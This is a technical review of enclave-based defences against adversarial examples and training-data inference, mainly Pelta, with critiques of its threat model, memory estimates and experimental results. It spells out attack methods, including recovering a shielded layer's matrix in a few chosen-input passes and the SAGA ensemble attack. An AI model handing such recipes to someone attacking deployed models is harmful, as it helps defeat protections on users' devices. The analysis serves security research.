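$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = \delta u^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = \delta, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u} = W^{\top}\delta.$$

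The first two expressions are parameter gradients, and the first contains $u$, the data that entered the layer. If this is the model's first layer, $u$ is the training image, and anyone who sees both parameter gradients can recover it by dividing a row of the first by the matching non-zero entry of the second. The third expression is the gradient with respect to the layer's input. It contains the weights $W$ and gives a direction in which to perturb that input.

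DarkneTZ (Mo, Shamsabadi et al., 2020), a system built for Arm TrustZone, defends against membership inference, where an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. A model's last layers reveal the most about membership because they learn details specific to the training task, while the first layers learn general features such as colours. DarkneTZ therefore runs the last layers in the enclave and leaves the earlier ones in ordinary memory. Hiding the output layer alone made the attack no better than random guessing and added 3% overhead.

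GradSec comes from Ait Messaoud, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone*. It assumes that someone with full control of a client device follows the federated learning protocol but reads everything in memory. On a five-layer image classifier, the layers that GradSec had to hide depended on the attack:

| Attack on the training data | Layers hidden by DarkneTZ | Layers hidden by GradSec |
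|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing a training image | 2 | 2 |
| Membership inference | 5 | 5 |
| Both of these | 2 to 5 | 2 and 5 |
| Inferring a property, such as gender | 2 to 5 | Two at a time, in rotation |

The reconstruction attack starts with a random image and adjusts it until the parameter gradients it produces match those the attacker observed. DarkneTZ can hide only consecutive layers, so blocking both reconstruction and membership inference means hiding everything from layer 2 onwards. GradSec can hide two layers without hiding those between them, which reduced the trusted part of the system by 30% and training time by 8.3%.

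Queyrut and colleagues put a third system, PPFL, in the same group. They say Pelta differs from all three because it hides the gradient with respect to the input image.

### Why the hidden layers must include the first

If an enclave hides only the last layers, as DarkneTZ does, an attacker can work with the layers before them. Let $F$ be the clear part of the network, from the pixels up to the enclave. The attacker picks an image $x_t$ from another class and changes the original image to reduce

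$$\| F(x') - F(x_t) \|^2.$$

The gradient of this distance uses only the Jacobians of the clear layers, which the attacker has. If $F(x')$ comes close enough to $F(x_t)$, the hidden layers will give the altered image the other image's label, whatever their weights are. The limit on pixel changes usually prevents an exact match. The method should work less well when the clear part is short, because the early layers keep much of the difference between two photographs. The clear part is almost the entire network when only the output layer is hidden.

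Hiding only a middle layer has the same weakness, and a worse one in federated training. The layers before it run in ordinary memory and must be trained, so the enclave has to pass them the gradient at its input. An attacker can submit a candidate image as a training example, read the returned gradient and multiply it by the Jacobians of the earlier layers, which are all visible, to get the exact input gradient. Queyrut and colleagues therefore call masking only an intermediate layer useless. GradSec's defence against reconstruction, which hides layer 2 and leaves layer 1 visible, would be open to this attack.

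When the enclave holds the first layers, training does not require the gradient with respect to the pixels, because there are no earlier layers to update. The enclave can therefore compute the updates to its own weights without releasing that gradient.

On a device that only runs inference, no gradients have to pass back through the enclave, so a hidden middle layer leaves a gap in the chain rule. The gap helps the defender only if the attacker cannot fill it, and some layers are easy to replace. If the hidden layer only computes $Wu + b$ with $n$ inputs, the attacker can send in a vector of zeros to get $b$, then $n$ vectors with a single 1 to get the columns of $W$. Many networks also have residual connections, in which a block adds its result to its own input. The Jacobian of such a block is $I + A$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $A$ comes from the block's hidden weights. An attacker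 who ignores $A$ and passes the gradient straight through may still get a useful direction.

The first layer of a vision transformer has no such bypass, since it turns patches of pixels into vectors of a different kind. An attacker can still probe it with chosen inputs, because they control the pixels and see what leaves the enclave. Hiding the layer next to the input is necessary but not enough, so Pelta hides more than a single linear step.

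### What the research on local models covers

Few researchers have built defences for this problem. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 works from 2019 to 2025 on the security of models that run on phones and other small devices. Ten of these are earlier surveys, 17 present attacks and 44 present defences. The largest group of attack papers, 6 of the 17, covers adversarial attacks, but the reviewers found no defence paper that targets such attacks. They counted 27 defences that protect intellectual property, mostly by preventing model theft, and 10 that protect private data.

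The review's finding of no defences applies to models that arrive on the device already trained, because the review excludes papers on federated learning or other distributed training. Pelta's papers describe it as a defence for federated learning.

The counts also depend on how the reviewers sort papers. They file each one under its main technique, so REOM and REDLC count as attacks on intellectual property although both lead to adversarial examples. Counting them as adversarial attacks would raise the adversarial share to 8 of 17. Among the defences, the reviewers list FakeNN only under model theft, although they describe it as combating adversarial attacks too.

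Some of the defences against theft probably also hinder adversarial attacks. Fifteen of the 44 divide the model so that sensitive parts run in an enclave, and any that hide the first layers also withhold part of the input gradient. But resistance to theft doesn't measure robust accuracy. An attacker who can't steal a model that performs well on ordinary images may still get gradients that point in roughly the right direction, which is all they need to craft adversarial examples.

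### Writing down the attacker

Whether a step on the ladder hides enough depends on the attacker. A short written description of the attacker records the designer's assumptions and gives testers something to test against. The table lists four entries for such a description, with the assumptions of Queyrut and colleagues as an example.

| Entry | What to write down | Pelta's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
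| Access | Which weights, intermediate values and outputs the attacker can read; whether the device trains or only runs the model; whether attacks on the enclave itself count | Everything outside the shielded layers, possibly including stored gradients; the enclave is unbreakable |
| Query budget | How many inputs the attacker can run, and what enforces the limit | A limited number of passes, with no figure |
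| Prior knowledge | Architecture, training method and data; public models that may share the hidden weights | No prior knowledge of the shielded parameters |
| Time | How long the copy stays current, and what computing power the attacker has | Limited, until a newer model replaces the copy |

The query budget should be a number. If a phone classifies 20 images a second and does not limit queries, an attacker can run about 12 million in a week. A lower budget needs a mechanism to enforce it, such as a counter inside the enclave that survives a restart.

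How long an attacker can work on the same model depends on where it is used. In federated learning, a new model may arrive after every round, while the model in a camera may stay the same for years. An argument that the attacker will run out of time in federated learning therefore doesn't carry over to the camera.

The attacker's prior knowledge is the easiest part to misjudge. Developers often start from a public model and train it further on their own data, which may leave the first layers close to the published ones. Queyrut and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use common public parameters to approximate the hidden layers, and suggest that defenders train their own. The risk is realistic, since Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack that identified the public models behind real Android apps and used them to craft adversarial examples, with a success rate of 71.7%.

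For a plant-recognition app with shielded first layers, a completed description might read: "The attacker has full control of one phone and can read everything outside the enclave. They can run 12 million images a week through the model because the enclave does not count queries. They know the architecture and have the public model that training started from. They have one graphics card and six months until the next release."

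## Shielding the first layers in an enclave

Pelta runs a model's first few operations inside an enclave, so an attacker can calculate the adjoint but not the Jacobians that connect it to the pixels.

### A two-input example

Suppose a model has two inputs. Its hidden part multiplies them by

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and applies a ReLU. Its visible part adds up the two results with weights 1 and −2 to give a score, and the label changes if the score rises above zero.

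For the input (1, 0.5), the multiplication gives 1.5 and 1. Both are positive, so the ReLU leaves them alone, and the score is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The attacker can read the visible weights and so knows the adjoint, (1, −2). Raising the first hidden result raises the score, and raising the second lowers it. To find out what the inputs do, the attacker also needs $W$:

$$\nabla_x\,\text{score} = W^{\top}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

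With this gradient, the attacker would increase the first input and decrease the second. The table shows how each way of changing both inputs by 0.1 affects the score.

| First input | Second input | New score |
|---|---|---|
| + 0.1 | − 0.1 | −0.1 |
| − 0.1 | − 0.1 | −0.3 |
| + 0.1 | + 0.1 | −0.7 |
| − 0.1 | + 0.1 | −0.9 |

A second step in the right direction takes the score to 0.3 and changes the label. With two inputs, the attacker can try all four combinations, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which gives $2^{3072}$ combinations.

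The adjoint happens to have the same signs as the true gradient here, so an attacker who used it unchanged would step the right way. That is luck. Suppose the hidden matrix were

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1.5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input (1, 0.5), the hidden part would still produce 1.5 and 1, so the score and the adjoint would be the same as before. But the gradient would be (−2, 3), and the step that worked for $W$ would lower the score to −1. The attacker can't tell from one input which matrix is in the enclave, but could by running a few more, which Pelta does not prevent.

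In a real model, the adjoint often doesn't have the shape of an image. For the vision transformer ViT-L/16, it consists of 197 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, while the image is a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel. The attacker needs some way to convert the adjoint to the image's shape.

### Choosing what to hide

Queyrut and colleagues describe Pelta as an operation on a computational graph. Every value in the model is a node in this graph, including the image, the weights and each intermediate result. If the model uses one value to compute another, the first is a parent of the second. The image and the weights have no parents and are called leaves. Pelta starts from a point chosen by the defender and works back towards the image:

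1. The defender selects the deepest nodes to hide, such as the output of the first ReLU.
2. The algorithm moves the value of each selected node into the enclave.
3. It looks up the node's parents.
4. If a parent is the image, it computes the node's Jacobian with respect to the image and puts that in the enclave too.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for each parent until it reaches the leaves.

In the two-input model, the defender would select the ReLU's output. The algorithm hides that output and moves back to the product $Wx$. It hides the product and its Jacobian, which is $W$, and finally the leaf $W$ itself.

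The intermediate values have to be in the enclave because an attacker can use them to work out the Jacobians. For instance, an attacker can work out the Jacobian of a ReLU just from which of its inputs are positive. On a device that doesn't store gradients, the defender can skip step 4 and hide just the weights and intermediate values.

If $u_L$ is the value that leaves the enclave, the attacker's position is

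$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\left(\frac{\partial u_L}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}}_{\text{hidden}}\; \underbrace{\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u_L}}_{\text{adjoint, visible}}.$$

When several operations use the image directly, the gradient is a sum with one term for each operation. Hiding one term would be enough to make the sum wrong. Pelta hides them all, which is safer because a gradient missing only one term could still point in a direction useful to an attacker.

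Anyone who implements the algorithm from the papers will run into two problems. One is that step 4 stores a Jacobian only if the parent is the image. Queyrut and colleagues justify this by noting that an attacker treats only the image as adjustable. This justifies ignoring Jacobians with respect to weights, but if the enclave holds two layers, the Jacobian of the second layer with respect to the first layer's output is also a factor in the input gradient and has to stay hidden. Elsewhere in the papers, they ask for the Jacobians of every shielded layer, and a designer should follow that version.

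The other problem is that step 2 puts the selected node's value in the enclave, although the first clear layer needs it to run. In their discussion of system overhead, Queyrut and colleagues accept that the device has to take this value out of the enclave. An attacker who controls the device can therefore record it for any image they choose.

### What Pelta assumes

The attacker in Pelta's threat model is an "honest-but-curious" client, which follows the federated learning protocol and sends genuine updates but reads whatever it can on its own device and looks for adversarial examples there. Queyrut and colleagues also mention clients that send poisoned updates or plant a hidden trigger in the shared model. The threat model excludes these clients because they break the protocol, and none of the tests cover them.

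The attacker can run the model as a normal user would and may find gradients already stored in memory, because a device computes them when it takes part in training. The enclave is assumed to be "impregnable", which rules out leaks through side channels such as timing or power use. Federated training also updates the shielded layers, so the server has to send their new weights to the enclave in encrypted form, and the enclave has to encrypt its updates before they leave. Queyrut and colleagues assume that secure channels for this exist.

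The most important assumption is that the attacker knows nothing about the hidden weights in advance. Queyrut and colleagues argue that such an attacker can only use BPDA with a trained stand-in for the hidden layers. They add that training the stand-in gets harder as the defender hides more of the model, because the attacker would need resources comparable to those of the whole federated system. That may be true if the enclave holds most of the model. In their experiments, however, the enclave held less than 4% of every model for which they give a figure, and training a stand-in for such a small part should take far fewer resources than training the model did.

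### Hidden operations in each model

Queyrut and colleagues applied Pelta to three families of image classifier. In each, they tried to hide either two operations with learned weights or one operation that an attacker cannot invert, so that the attacker could not determine the weights with certainty by comparing inputs with outputs.

**Vision transformers (ViT).** The enclave cuts the image into $N$ patches, multiplies each patch $p_j$ by a matrix $E$ to get a vector, and adds a learned vector $q_j$ that marks the patch's position. In front of these it puts one more learned vector, $c$, with a position vector of its own. The output is a list of $N + 1$ vectors:

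$$c + q_0,\qquad p_1 E + q_1,\qquad \dots,\qquad p_N E + q_N.$$

Only this list leaves the enclave. All the attention layers, which relate the patches to one another, stay in ordinary memory.

**ResNets** are convolutional networks with residual connections. The enclave holds the first convolution, the batch normalisation that rescales its output, and the first ReLU.

**Big Transfer models (BiT)** are much larger relatives of the ResNets. The enclave holds the first convolution, whose filter weights the model standardises before use, and the operation after it. That operation is max-pooling (keeping only the largest value in each small area) in the first paper and padding (adding a border) in the second.

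The ResNet shield comes closest to the stated aim, because its ReLU discards negative values, so the ReLU's output doesn't determine its input. The ViT shield multiplies by one set of learned weights and adds another, which is a single step of the form $Ax + b$, the easiest kind of layer to recover with chosen inputs. The BiT shield in the second paper has a similar weakness, because a convolution with fixed filters is linear. Standardising the filters obscures their original weights, but the attacker only needs the standardised ones.

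### How much enclave memory it takes

The two papers give quite different estimates of the memory that the shield needs. The percentages are the shielded share of each model.

| Model | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 12.01 MB (0.350%) | 15.16 MB (1.34%) |
| ViT-B/16 | no figure | 11.97 MB (3.61%) |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 16.95 MB (0.004%) | 65.20 KB (0.0045%) |
| BiT-M-R152x4 | no figure | 322.14 KB (0.0092%) |

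Both sets of figures are theoretical. For the second paper, Queyrut and colleagues added up the sizes of all the hidden weights, intermediate values and gradients at 4 bytes per number, assuming the worst case, in which the enclave deletes nothing until the calculation is over. They used the ImageNet versions of the models, while the first paper covered only CIFAR-10.

The ViT figures are plausible. At the standard image size, the matrix $E$ in ViT-L/16 has 768 × 1,024 entries, and it and its gradient each take up 3.1 MB. The position vectors, the patches and their products with $E$ take up several more megabytes. The two percentages are harder to reconcile. About 1 million of the roughly 300 million weights are hidden, or a third of one percent, which fits the first paper. The second paper's 1.34% must include something else as well.

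The estimates for BiT-M-R101x3 differ by a factor of about 260, and the lower one looks wrong. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, stored as 4-byte numbers, takes up about 600 KB. That is nine times the 65.20 KB that the second paper estimates for everything in the enclave, including the output of the first convolution. An enclave could use less memory by processing the image in small pieces, but the estimate is meant to describe the worst case.

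For a ViT-L/16 and a BiT together, the first paper gives a total of 28.96 MB and the second gives less than 16 MB. The lower total would fit comfortably in a 30 MB TrustZone enclave, but the higher one would leave about 1 MB for the code and everything else. The higher figure is the safer one to plan with until someone measures the real one.

The hidden part hardly grows when the model gets deeper, because extra layers go outside the enclave. That makes the approach attractive for large models on small devices.

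### Attacks on single models

In the second paper, Queyrut and colleagues used 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of small photograph, in 100 classes) and ImageNet. They attacked six models on each CIFAR dataset and four on ImageNet, with and without the shield. The five attacks were FGSM, PGD, the momentum method, Auto-PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

The attacks need a gradient with the shape of an image, but the shield leaves only the adjoint. The attacker therefore used a transposed convolution, which spreads each vector of the adjoint over a patch of pixels by multiplying it by a grid of numbers called a kernel. The kernel was random, and the attacker did not train it to imitate the hidden layers. Queyrut and colleagues say that this method is not guaranteed to find adversarial examples. They included it to see whether the adjoint still helps an attacker with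 few resources and no knowledge of the hidden weights.

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for some of the single models. The last row is for a pair of models under a different attack, the Self-Attention Gradient Attack.

| Model | Attack | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | PGD | 1.2% | 99.2% |
| ViT-L/16 | Auto-PGD | 0.0% | 90.6% |
| ResNet-56 | FGSM | 23.9% | 75.6% |
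| ResNet-56 | PGD | 0.0% | 81.3% |
| ResNet-56 | Auto-PGD | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | PGD | 0.0% | 74.1% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | Auto-PGD | 0.0% | 57.3% |
| ViT-L/16 and BiT-M-R101x3 | Self-Attention Gradient Attack | 27.2% | 98.8% |

All these percentages cover only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. On ImageNet, the shielded ViT-L/16 kept 93.9% robust accuracy under PGD, but it classifies only 82.7% of unaltered images correctly. Its chance of classifying a random image correctly under attack is therefore about 78%.

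The shield raised robust accuracy for every model under every attack. It worked best against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which fooled the unshielded models every time and the shielded ones at most 6% of the time. Auto-PGD was the most successful attack on all 16 shielded combinations of model and dataset. Robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was between 86.5% and 90.6% for the shielded vision transformers and between 57.1% and 73.4% for the shielded convolutional models.

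An attacker with an untrained, random kernel still fooled a shielded ResNet-56 with 43% of images. One reason may be that Auto-PGD doesn't rely on the gradient alone. It tracks the loss and can return to the best point it has found, so it makes some progress even if its directions are poor. In these tests it also had a budget of 5,000 queries, while PGD took 20 steps.

Queyrut and colleagues attribute the gap between convolutional models and vision transformers to what the shielded layers do to the image. A first convolution keeps the image's layout, so the adjoint still shows which areas matter, and stretching it back to the size of the image recovers some of this information. The first layer of a vision transformer turns each patch into a vector without this layout. They conclude that a convolutional model needs more of its layers in the enclave.

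This explanation is reasonable, but the experiments don't rule out others. BiT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 98.8% when Queyrut and colleagues changed each pixel at random within the limit, and 74.1% under PGD with the shield on. If the random changes were spread evenly over the permitted range, their average size was half the limit, whereas PGD pushes many pixels to the limit. A transposed convolution also produces regular patterns, which may disturb a convolutional network more than pixel-by-pixel noise does. Running the same attack with the adjoint of an unrelated image would show how much of the damage comes from information about the image being attacked.

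They also report that larger models are generally more robust once shielded, but the evidence is mixed. ViT-L/16 did better than the smaller ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 under all five attacks. But under Auto-PGD, BiT-M-R101x3 did no better than the far smaller ResNet-56, and on ImageNet the larger of the two BiT models did worse than the smaller one.

### Attacks on an ensemble

Queyrut and colleagues built an ensemble of a ViT and a BiT that chooses one of the two at random for each image. The idea is that adversarial examples transfer poorly between transformers and convolutional networks, so an image that fools one model will usually not fool the other.

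Mahmood, Mahmood and van Dijk devised the Self-Attention Gradient Attack (SAGA) in 2021 to get past this kind of defence by attacking both models at once. Each step follows the sign of a weighted sum of two input gradients, $g_k$ from the convolutional model and $g_v$ from the transformer:

$$x^{(t+1)} = x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\beta\, g_k + (1 - \beta)\, \phi_v \odot g_v\big).$$

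Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The attacker sets the weight $\beta$ by hand. The factor $\phi_v$ estimates how much attention the transformer pays to each part of the image. ViT-L/16 has 24 blocks with 16 attention heads each, so for this model

$$\phi_v = (M_1 M_2 \cdots M_{24}) \odot x^{(t)}, \qquad M_l = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{16}\big(A_{l,h} + I\big).$$

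$A_{l,h}$ is the matrix of attention weights in head $h$ of block $l$, and the identity matrix $I$ accounts for the residual connection around each block. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\phi_v$ is never negative, so it never reverses the transformer's gradient. When the two models' gradients have opposite signs at a pixel, $\phi_v$ determines which one the attack follows.

For example, suppose the convolutional model's gradient at one pixel is 3 and the transformer's is −0.001. On CIFAR-10 the attacker used $\beta = 0.0002$, so the first term is 0.0006 and the second is about $-0.001\,\phi_v$. If $\phi_v$ is 1, the sum is negative and the pixel gets darker, matching the sign of the transformer's gradient. If $\phi_v$ is 0.3, the sum is positive and the pixel gets brighter. Pelta hides both gradients but leaves the attention weights in ordinary memory, so the attacker can still calculate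 $\phi_v$.

On CIFAR-10, the attacker took ten steps of 0.0031, which add up to the usual limit of 0.031. The table shows robust accuracy for each choice of shield.

| Shielded | ViT-L/16 | BiT-M-R101x3 | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28.1% | 25.2% | 27.2% |
| ViT only | 99.2% | 0.3% | 49.7% |
| BiT only | 14.1% | 78.9% | 46.4% |
| Both | 99.5% | 98.5% | 98.8% |

Shielding only the ViT made BiT easier to fool. When both gradients are available, SAGA must balance the two. With the ViT gradient hidden, the whole perturbation went towards fooling BiT, whose robust accuracy fell from 25.2% to 0.3%.

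In that case, nearly every image fooled BiT and hardly any fooled ViT, so the ensemble's 49.7% reflects which model the system happened to choose each time. It doesn't mean that half of the images were safe. An attacker who can submit the same image three times would succeed at least once in about seven cases out of eight. If a designer has room to shield only one member of such an ensemble, an attacker can still target the other.

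With both models shielded, the ensemble's accuracy under SAGA was almost the same as its 98.9% under random noise. The results were weaker on the other datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where the ensemble's accuracy was 90.8% and 87.0% under SAGA, compared with 98.9% and 100% under random noise. Most of the loss came from BiT, whose accuracy was 82.2% and 76.2%.

The 98.8% also depends on the attacker's choice of method. Auto-PGD cut the shielded BiT's accuracy to 57.3% when it attacked that model alone, with the same limit on pixel changes. An attacker could use those images against the ensemble and ignore ViT. Even if ViT classified all of them correctly, choosing randomly between the two models would give an accuracy of about 79%. Nobody has run this test, but every part of it comes from the same paper, and the estimate suggests that 98.8% is about 20 points too high.

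### How strong the evidence is

Queyrut and colleagues simulated the enclave by running ordinary models and withholding the hidden quantities from the attack program. The code that Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber released runs entirely in PyTorch, and they used an A100, a data-centre graphics card with 40 GB of memory. A setting in a configuration file determines which of the two models is shielded. The simulation is a fair way to measure what an attacker can do without certain values, but it does not show whether the hidden layers fit in a real TrustZone enclave or how much shielding them would slow the device down. Queyrut and colleagues list measuring the speed as future work.

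The released code covers only the CIFAR-10 ensemble under SAGA, so anyone checking the results for single models or ImageNet has to reimplement those attacks. The two papers do not independently confirm each other, because their robust-accuracy figures for the CIFAR-10 ensemble are identical to the last digit and appear to come from the same experiment. No other team seems to have published a replication, and Queyrut does not seem to have published further work on Pelta.

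The weakness of the attacker matters more than the simulation. PGD with a random kernel left ViT-L/16 with 99.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.5% under random noise. Such a small difference is expected if the kernel is unrelated to the hidden matrix. The result shows that this model resists an attacker who doesn't try to learn the missing factor, but it doesn't show how hard that factor is to learn.

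One-step attacks also beat iterative ones in some cases, which Athalye and colleagues described as a warning sign of hidden gradients. On the shielded ResNet-56, a single FGSM step reduced robust accuracy to 75.6%, while 20 steps of PGD reduced it only to 81.3%. FGSM did better than PGD on 7 of the 16 shielded combinations, by 4.0 to 5.7 points on four of the CIFAR-10 models. Adding momentum weakened the attack on ResNet-56, leaving robust accuracy at 95.9%. Pelta hides gradients by design, so the sign is unsurprising, but it means that the iterative attacks were following bad directions and that their success rates are a poor estimate of what a competent attacker could achieve.

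Queyrut and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call BPDA a fundamental pitfall for masking techniques, and they list two attacks that still need study, using public first layers and training a stand-in for the hidden layers. They are less fair to the earlier criticism, which they describe as theoretical, because Athalye and colleagues had broken working defences in practice.

The Pelta paper also says that the method has "no defense capabilities against black-box attacks", because those attacks already assume that the whole model is hidden. This is an important limitation, since the attacker owns the device, can query the local copy at will, and does not need to use gradients. The experiments measure how much the shield hinders one group of attacks, and none of the five attacks on single models was designed to work without gradients.

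In the LexTech Institute's *Using enclaves against adversarial attacks in federated learning* (2023), written for a general audience, Schiavoni and Queyrut made stronger claims. They wrote that hiding less than 0.01% of a model is enough to mitigate the attacks, and that mitigation is complete in some scenarios. That figure is correct for the BiT models, but those were among the least well protected. The near-perfect results came from vision transformers, where the hidden share was at least 35 times as large. Schiavoni and Queyrut also wrote that stickers on road signs would no longer cause a misclassification, but neither of the 2023 papers reports a test with stickers.

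In the second paper, Queyrut and colleagues present Pelta as a complement to software defences. A defender could, for example, run it with randomisation or on an adversarially trained model. The researchers have not yet tested any such combination.

### Hiding more than the first layers

Origami (2019) and Serdab (2020) put the early layers in an enclave before Pelta did. *TEESlice* (2024) sorts partial designs into five groups by what they hide: the deep layers, the shallow layers, the intermediate layers, the weights with the largest magnitudes, or the non-linear layers. Origami and Serdab are both in the shallow group. Pelta added the aim of withholding the input gradient.

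*Amulet* (2025), a more recent paper on enclaves, criticizes all designs that leave whole layers outside the enclave, because they directly expose the information in those layers, whether they shield the first layers or the last. For an attacker crafting adversarial examples, that information is the adjoint and every value they could use to train a stand-in.

One response is to disguise the layers outside the enclave. According to *Amulet*, ShadowNet transforms the weights of the convolutional layers before sending them to an ordinary graphics processor, and keeps the ReLUs in the enclave. The attacker then sees only disguised weights and intermediate values, and cannot calculate a correct adjoint from them without undoing the transformation. An older system, Slalom, protects the intermediate values by encrypting the data it sends out for the linear layers.

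TEESlice takes another approach, which Tsiatsikas and colleagues call partition before training. The developer splits the model into public and private parts before training it, so that everything learned from private data ends up in small slices that fit in the enclave. This deals with attackers who already have the public model a product is based on, a case that Pelta's assumptions exclude. But TEESlice aims to prevent theft of the private weights. An attacker who wants adversarial examples could still compute gradients through the public part, and these might be close enough to the full model's gradients to be useful.

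The remaining option is to run the whole model inside the enclave. Queyrut and colleagues ruled this out for lack of memory, but the model doesn't have to be in the enclave all at once. T-Slices, another system in the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, cuts each layer into pieces and loads them into TrustZone one after another. Each layer's output stays in the secure region for the next layer to use. The model is unchanged, so it is as accurate as before.

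Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *TEE-X*, shrink the model instead. They replace each weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones:

$$w \;(n_i \times n_o) \;\approx\; A \;(n_i \times h) \cdot B \;(h \times n_o).$$

With 1,024 inputs, 1,024 outputs and $h = 128$, this takes 262,144 numbers instead of about a million. A smaller $h$ saves more memory and computation but loses more accuracy. To choose $h$ for each layer, they add noise to one layer at a time and measure how much accuracy drops, then give the more sensitive layers a larger value. They train the thinner matrices to reproduce the outputs of the original model. The complete vision transformer then runs in TrustZone on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and vehicles.

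Wilson and colleagues justify this effort as *Amulet* does, by arguing that a model that leaves the enclave at any stage gives the attacker something more to exploit. Like Queyrut and colleagues, they do not consider side channels.

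## Rebuilding the gradient across the shielded layers

Pelta's attacker can calculate the adjoint and lacks only the Jacobian of the shielded layers. The attacker could solve for it from the enclave's inputs and outputs, train a network to imitate the shielded layers, or take those layers from a public model. Queyrut and colleagues gave their attacker a random kernel instead, so their robust-accuracy figures don't measure robustness against any of these attacks.

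### Solving for the hidden matrix

The attacker can record the shield's output for any image. If the shield is affine, computing $Ax + b$ with fixed $A$ and $b$, a few such records determine $A$ exactly. This attack is derived from Pelta's published design. Queyrut and colleagues did not run it, so the counts below are calculated, not measured.

For the two-input model from the previous section, the attacker needs three forward passes, one on the original input and one with each value raised separately by 0.1.

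| Input | Shield's output | Change from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (1.5, 1) | |
| (1.1, 0.5) | (1.7, 1.05) | (0.2, 0.05) |
| (1, 0.6) | (1.4, 1.1) | (−0.1, 0.1) |

Dividing the changes by 0.1 gives (2, 0.5) and (−1, 1), which are the two columns of $W$. The attacker multiplies the adjoint (1, −2) by $W^{\top}$ and gets the true gradient, (1, −3). The other matrix, $W'$, gave the same output as $W$ for the original input but would give (1.6, 1.15) in the second row, so the attacker can tell them apart with one extra pass.

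The same subtraction works for any affine shield, because $b$ cancels:

$$\big(A(x + h e_i) + b\big) - \big(Ax + b\big) = h A e_i.$$

This holds for a step $h$ of any size, so the attacker can use steps large enough to make rounding errors negligible. Because $A$ is the same for every image, they need to measure it only once. Without shortcuts, that takes one pass per input value plus one for the baseline. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, that is 150,529 passes, or about two hours at 20 images a second.

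A vision transformer needs far fewer because it multiplies every patch by the same matrix $E$. Assume the standard input size of 224 by 224 pixels. ViT-L/16 cuts this into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and each patch has 768 values. If $p_j^{(k)}$ is patch $j$ of image $k$ and $u_j^{(k)}$ is the vector that the shield produces for it, then

$$u_j^{(k)} - u_j^{(0)} = \big(p_j^{(k)} - p_j^{(0)}\big)\, E.$$

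The position vector $q_j$ cancels. $E$ has 768 rows, so the attacker needs 768 linearly independent patch differences. Each image after the baseline supplies 196, so four supply 784. Five forward passes, including the baseline, are therefore enough.

The attacker can choose images that make solving for $E$ unnecessary. The baseline is completely black, and in the other four images each patch is black except for one value set to 1. Across these patches, that value takes all 768 possible positions, so each difference from the baseline is a row of $E$. The baseline also reveals the position vectors, since a black patch contributes nothing and leaves only $q_j$.

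Once the attacker has $E$, they can run ordinary PGD with exact gradients. The shielded ViT-L/16 should then do no better on CIFAR-10 than the unshielded one. In tests by Queyrut and colleagues, the model's robust accuracy under PGD was 1.2% without the shield and 99.2% with it. Their Auto-PGD attack was allowed 5,000 queries, a thousand times as many as this recovery needs.

Changing the patch design doesn't help the defender much. ViT-B/32, which they also tested, has 49 patches of 3,072 values each, so the attacker needs 63 images and a baseline. If a designer gave every patch its own matrix, the attacker could still probe all the patches at once and would need 769 passes, or about 40 seconds at 20 images a second.

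### What the recovery assumes

The attack depends on several conditions, and a designer could try to remove any of them:

- **The attacker reads the shield's output as it is.** An enclave could add random noise, but the attacker could average it out over repeated passes, and the noise would also reach the clear layers.
- **The attacker chooses the exact pixel values.** In Pelta, the ordinary world feeds the image to the enclave, which allows this. An enclave that took pictures straight from the camera would not.
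- **The shield computes the same function on every pass.** Federated training changes the weights each round, but five passes take a quarter of a second at 20 images a second.
- **The numbers are precise enough.** If the shield rounds its output to 8-bit integers, the attacker gets a blurred copy of $E$ and may need more images to sharpen it.

The recovery consists of five inferences on odd-looking images. Pelta's threat model allows an honest-but-curious client to run any inference, so the recovery neither breaks the enclave nor departs from the training protocol.

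### Hidden weights and hidden gradients

Queyrut and colleagues expected that hiding two operations with learned weights, or one that an attacker can't invert, would "likely" prevent this kind of reconstruction.

They are right that the attacker can't separate two combined operations. Suppose the shield applies a matrix $W_1$ and then another, $W_2$. The attacker can measure only the product $M = W_2 W_1$, and many pairs of matrices have the same product, just as 6 is both 2 × 3 and 1 × 6. But if $\delta$ is the adjoint, the input gradient is

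$$W_1^{\top} W_2^{\top} \delta = M^{\top} \delta,$$

which contains only the product. The individual matrices matter to a thief who wants the original weights. They make no difference to someone crafting adversarial examples.

The ViT shield is even easier, because its second operation is an addition and doesn't appear in the Jacobian. The extra vector $c$ and its position vector $q_0$ stay secret, because they leave the enclave only as a sum that the attacker can't split. But the attack doesn't need these weights, since neither depends on the image.

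The ReLU doesn't protect the ResNet shield, even though it can't be inverted. Where its output is positive, the output equals the input, so the attacker sees the affine result of the convolution and batch normalisation. Where its output is zero, the derivative is also zero, so the attacker doesn't need the discarded value.

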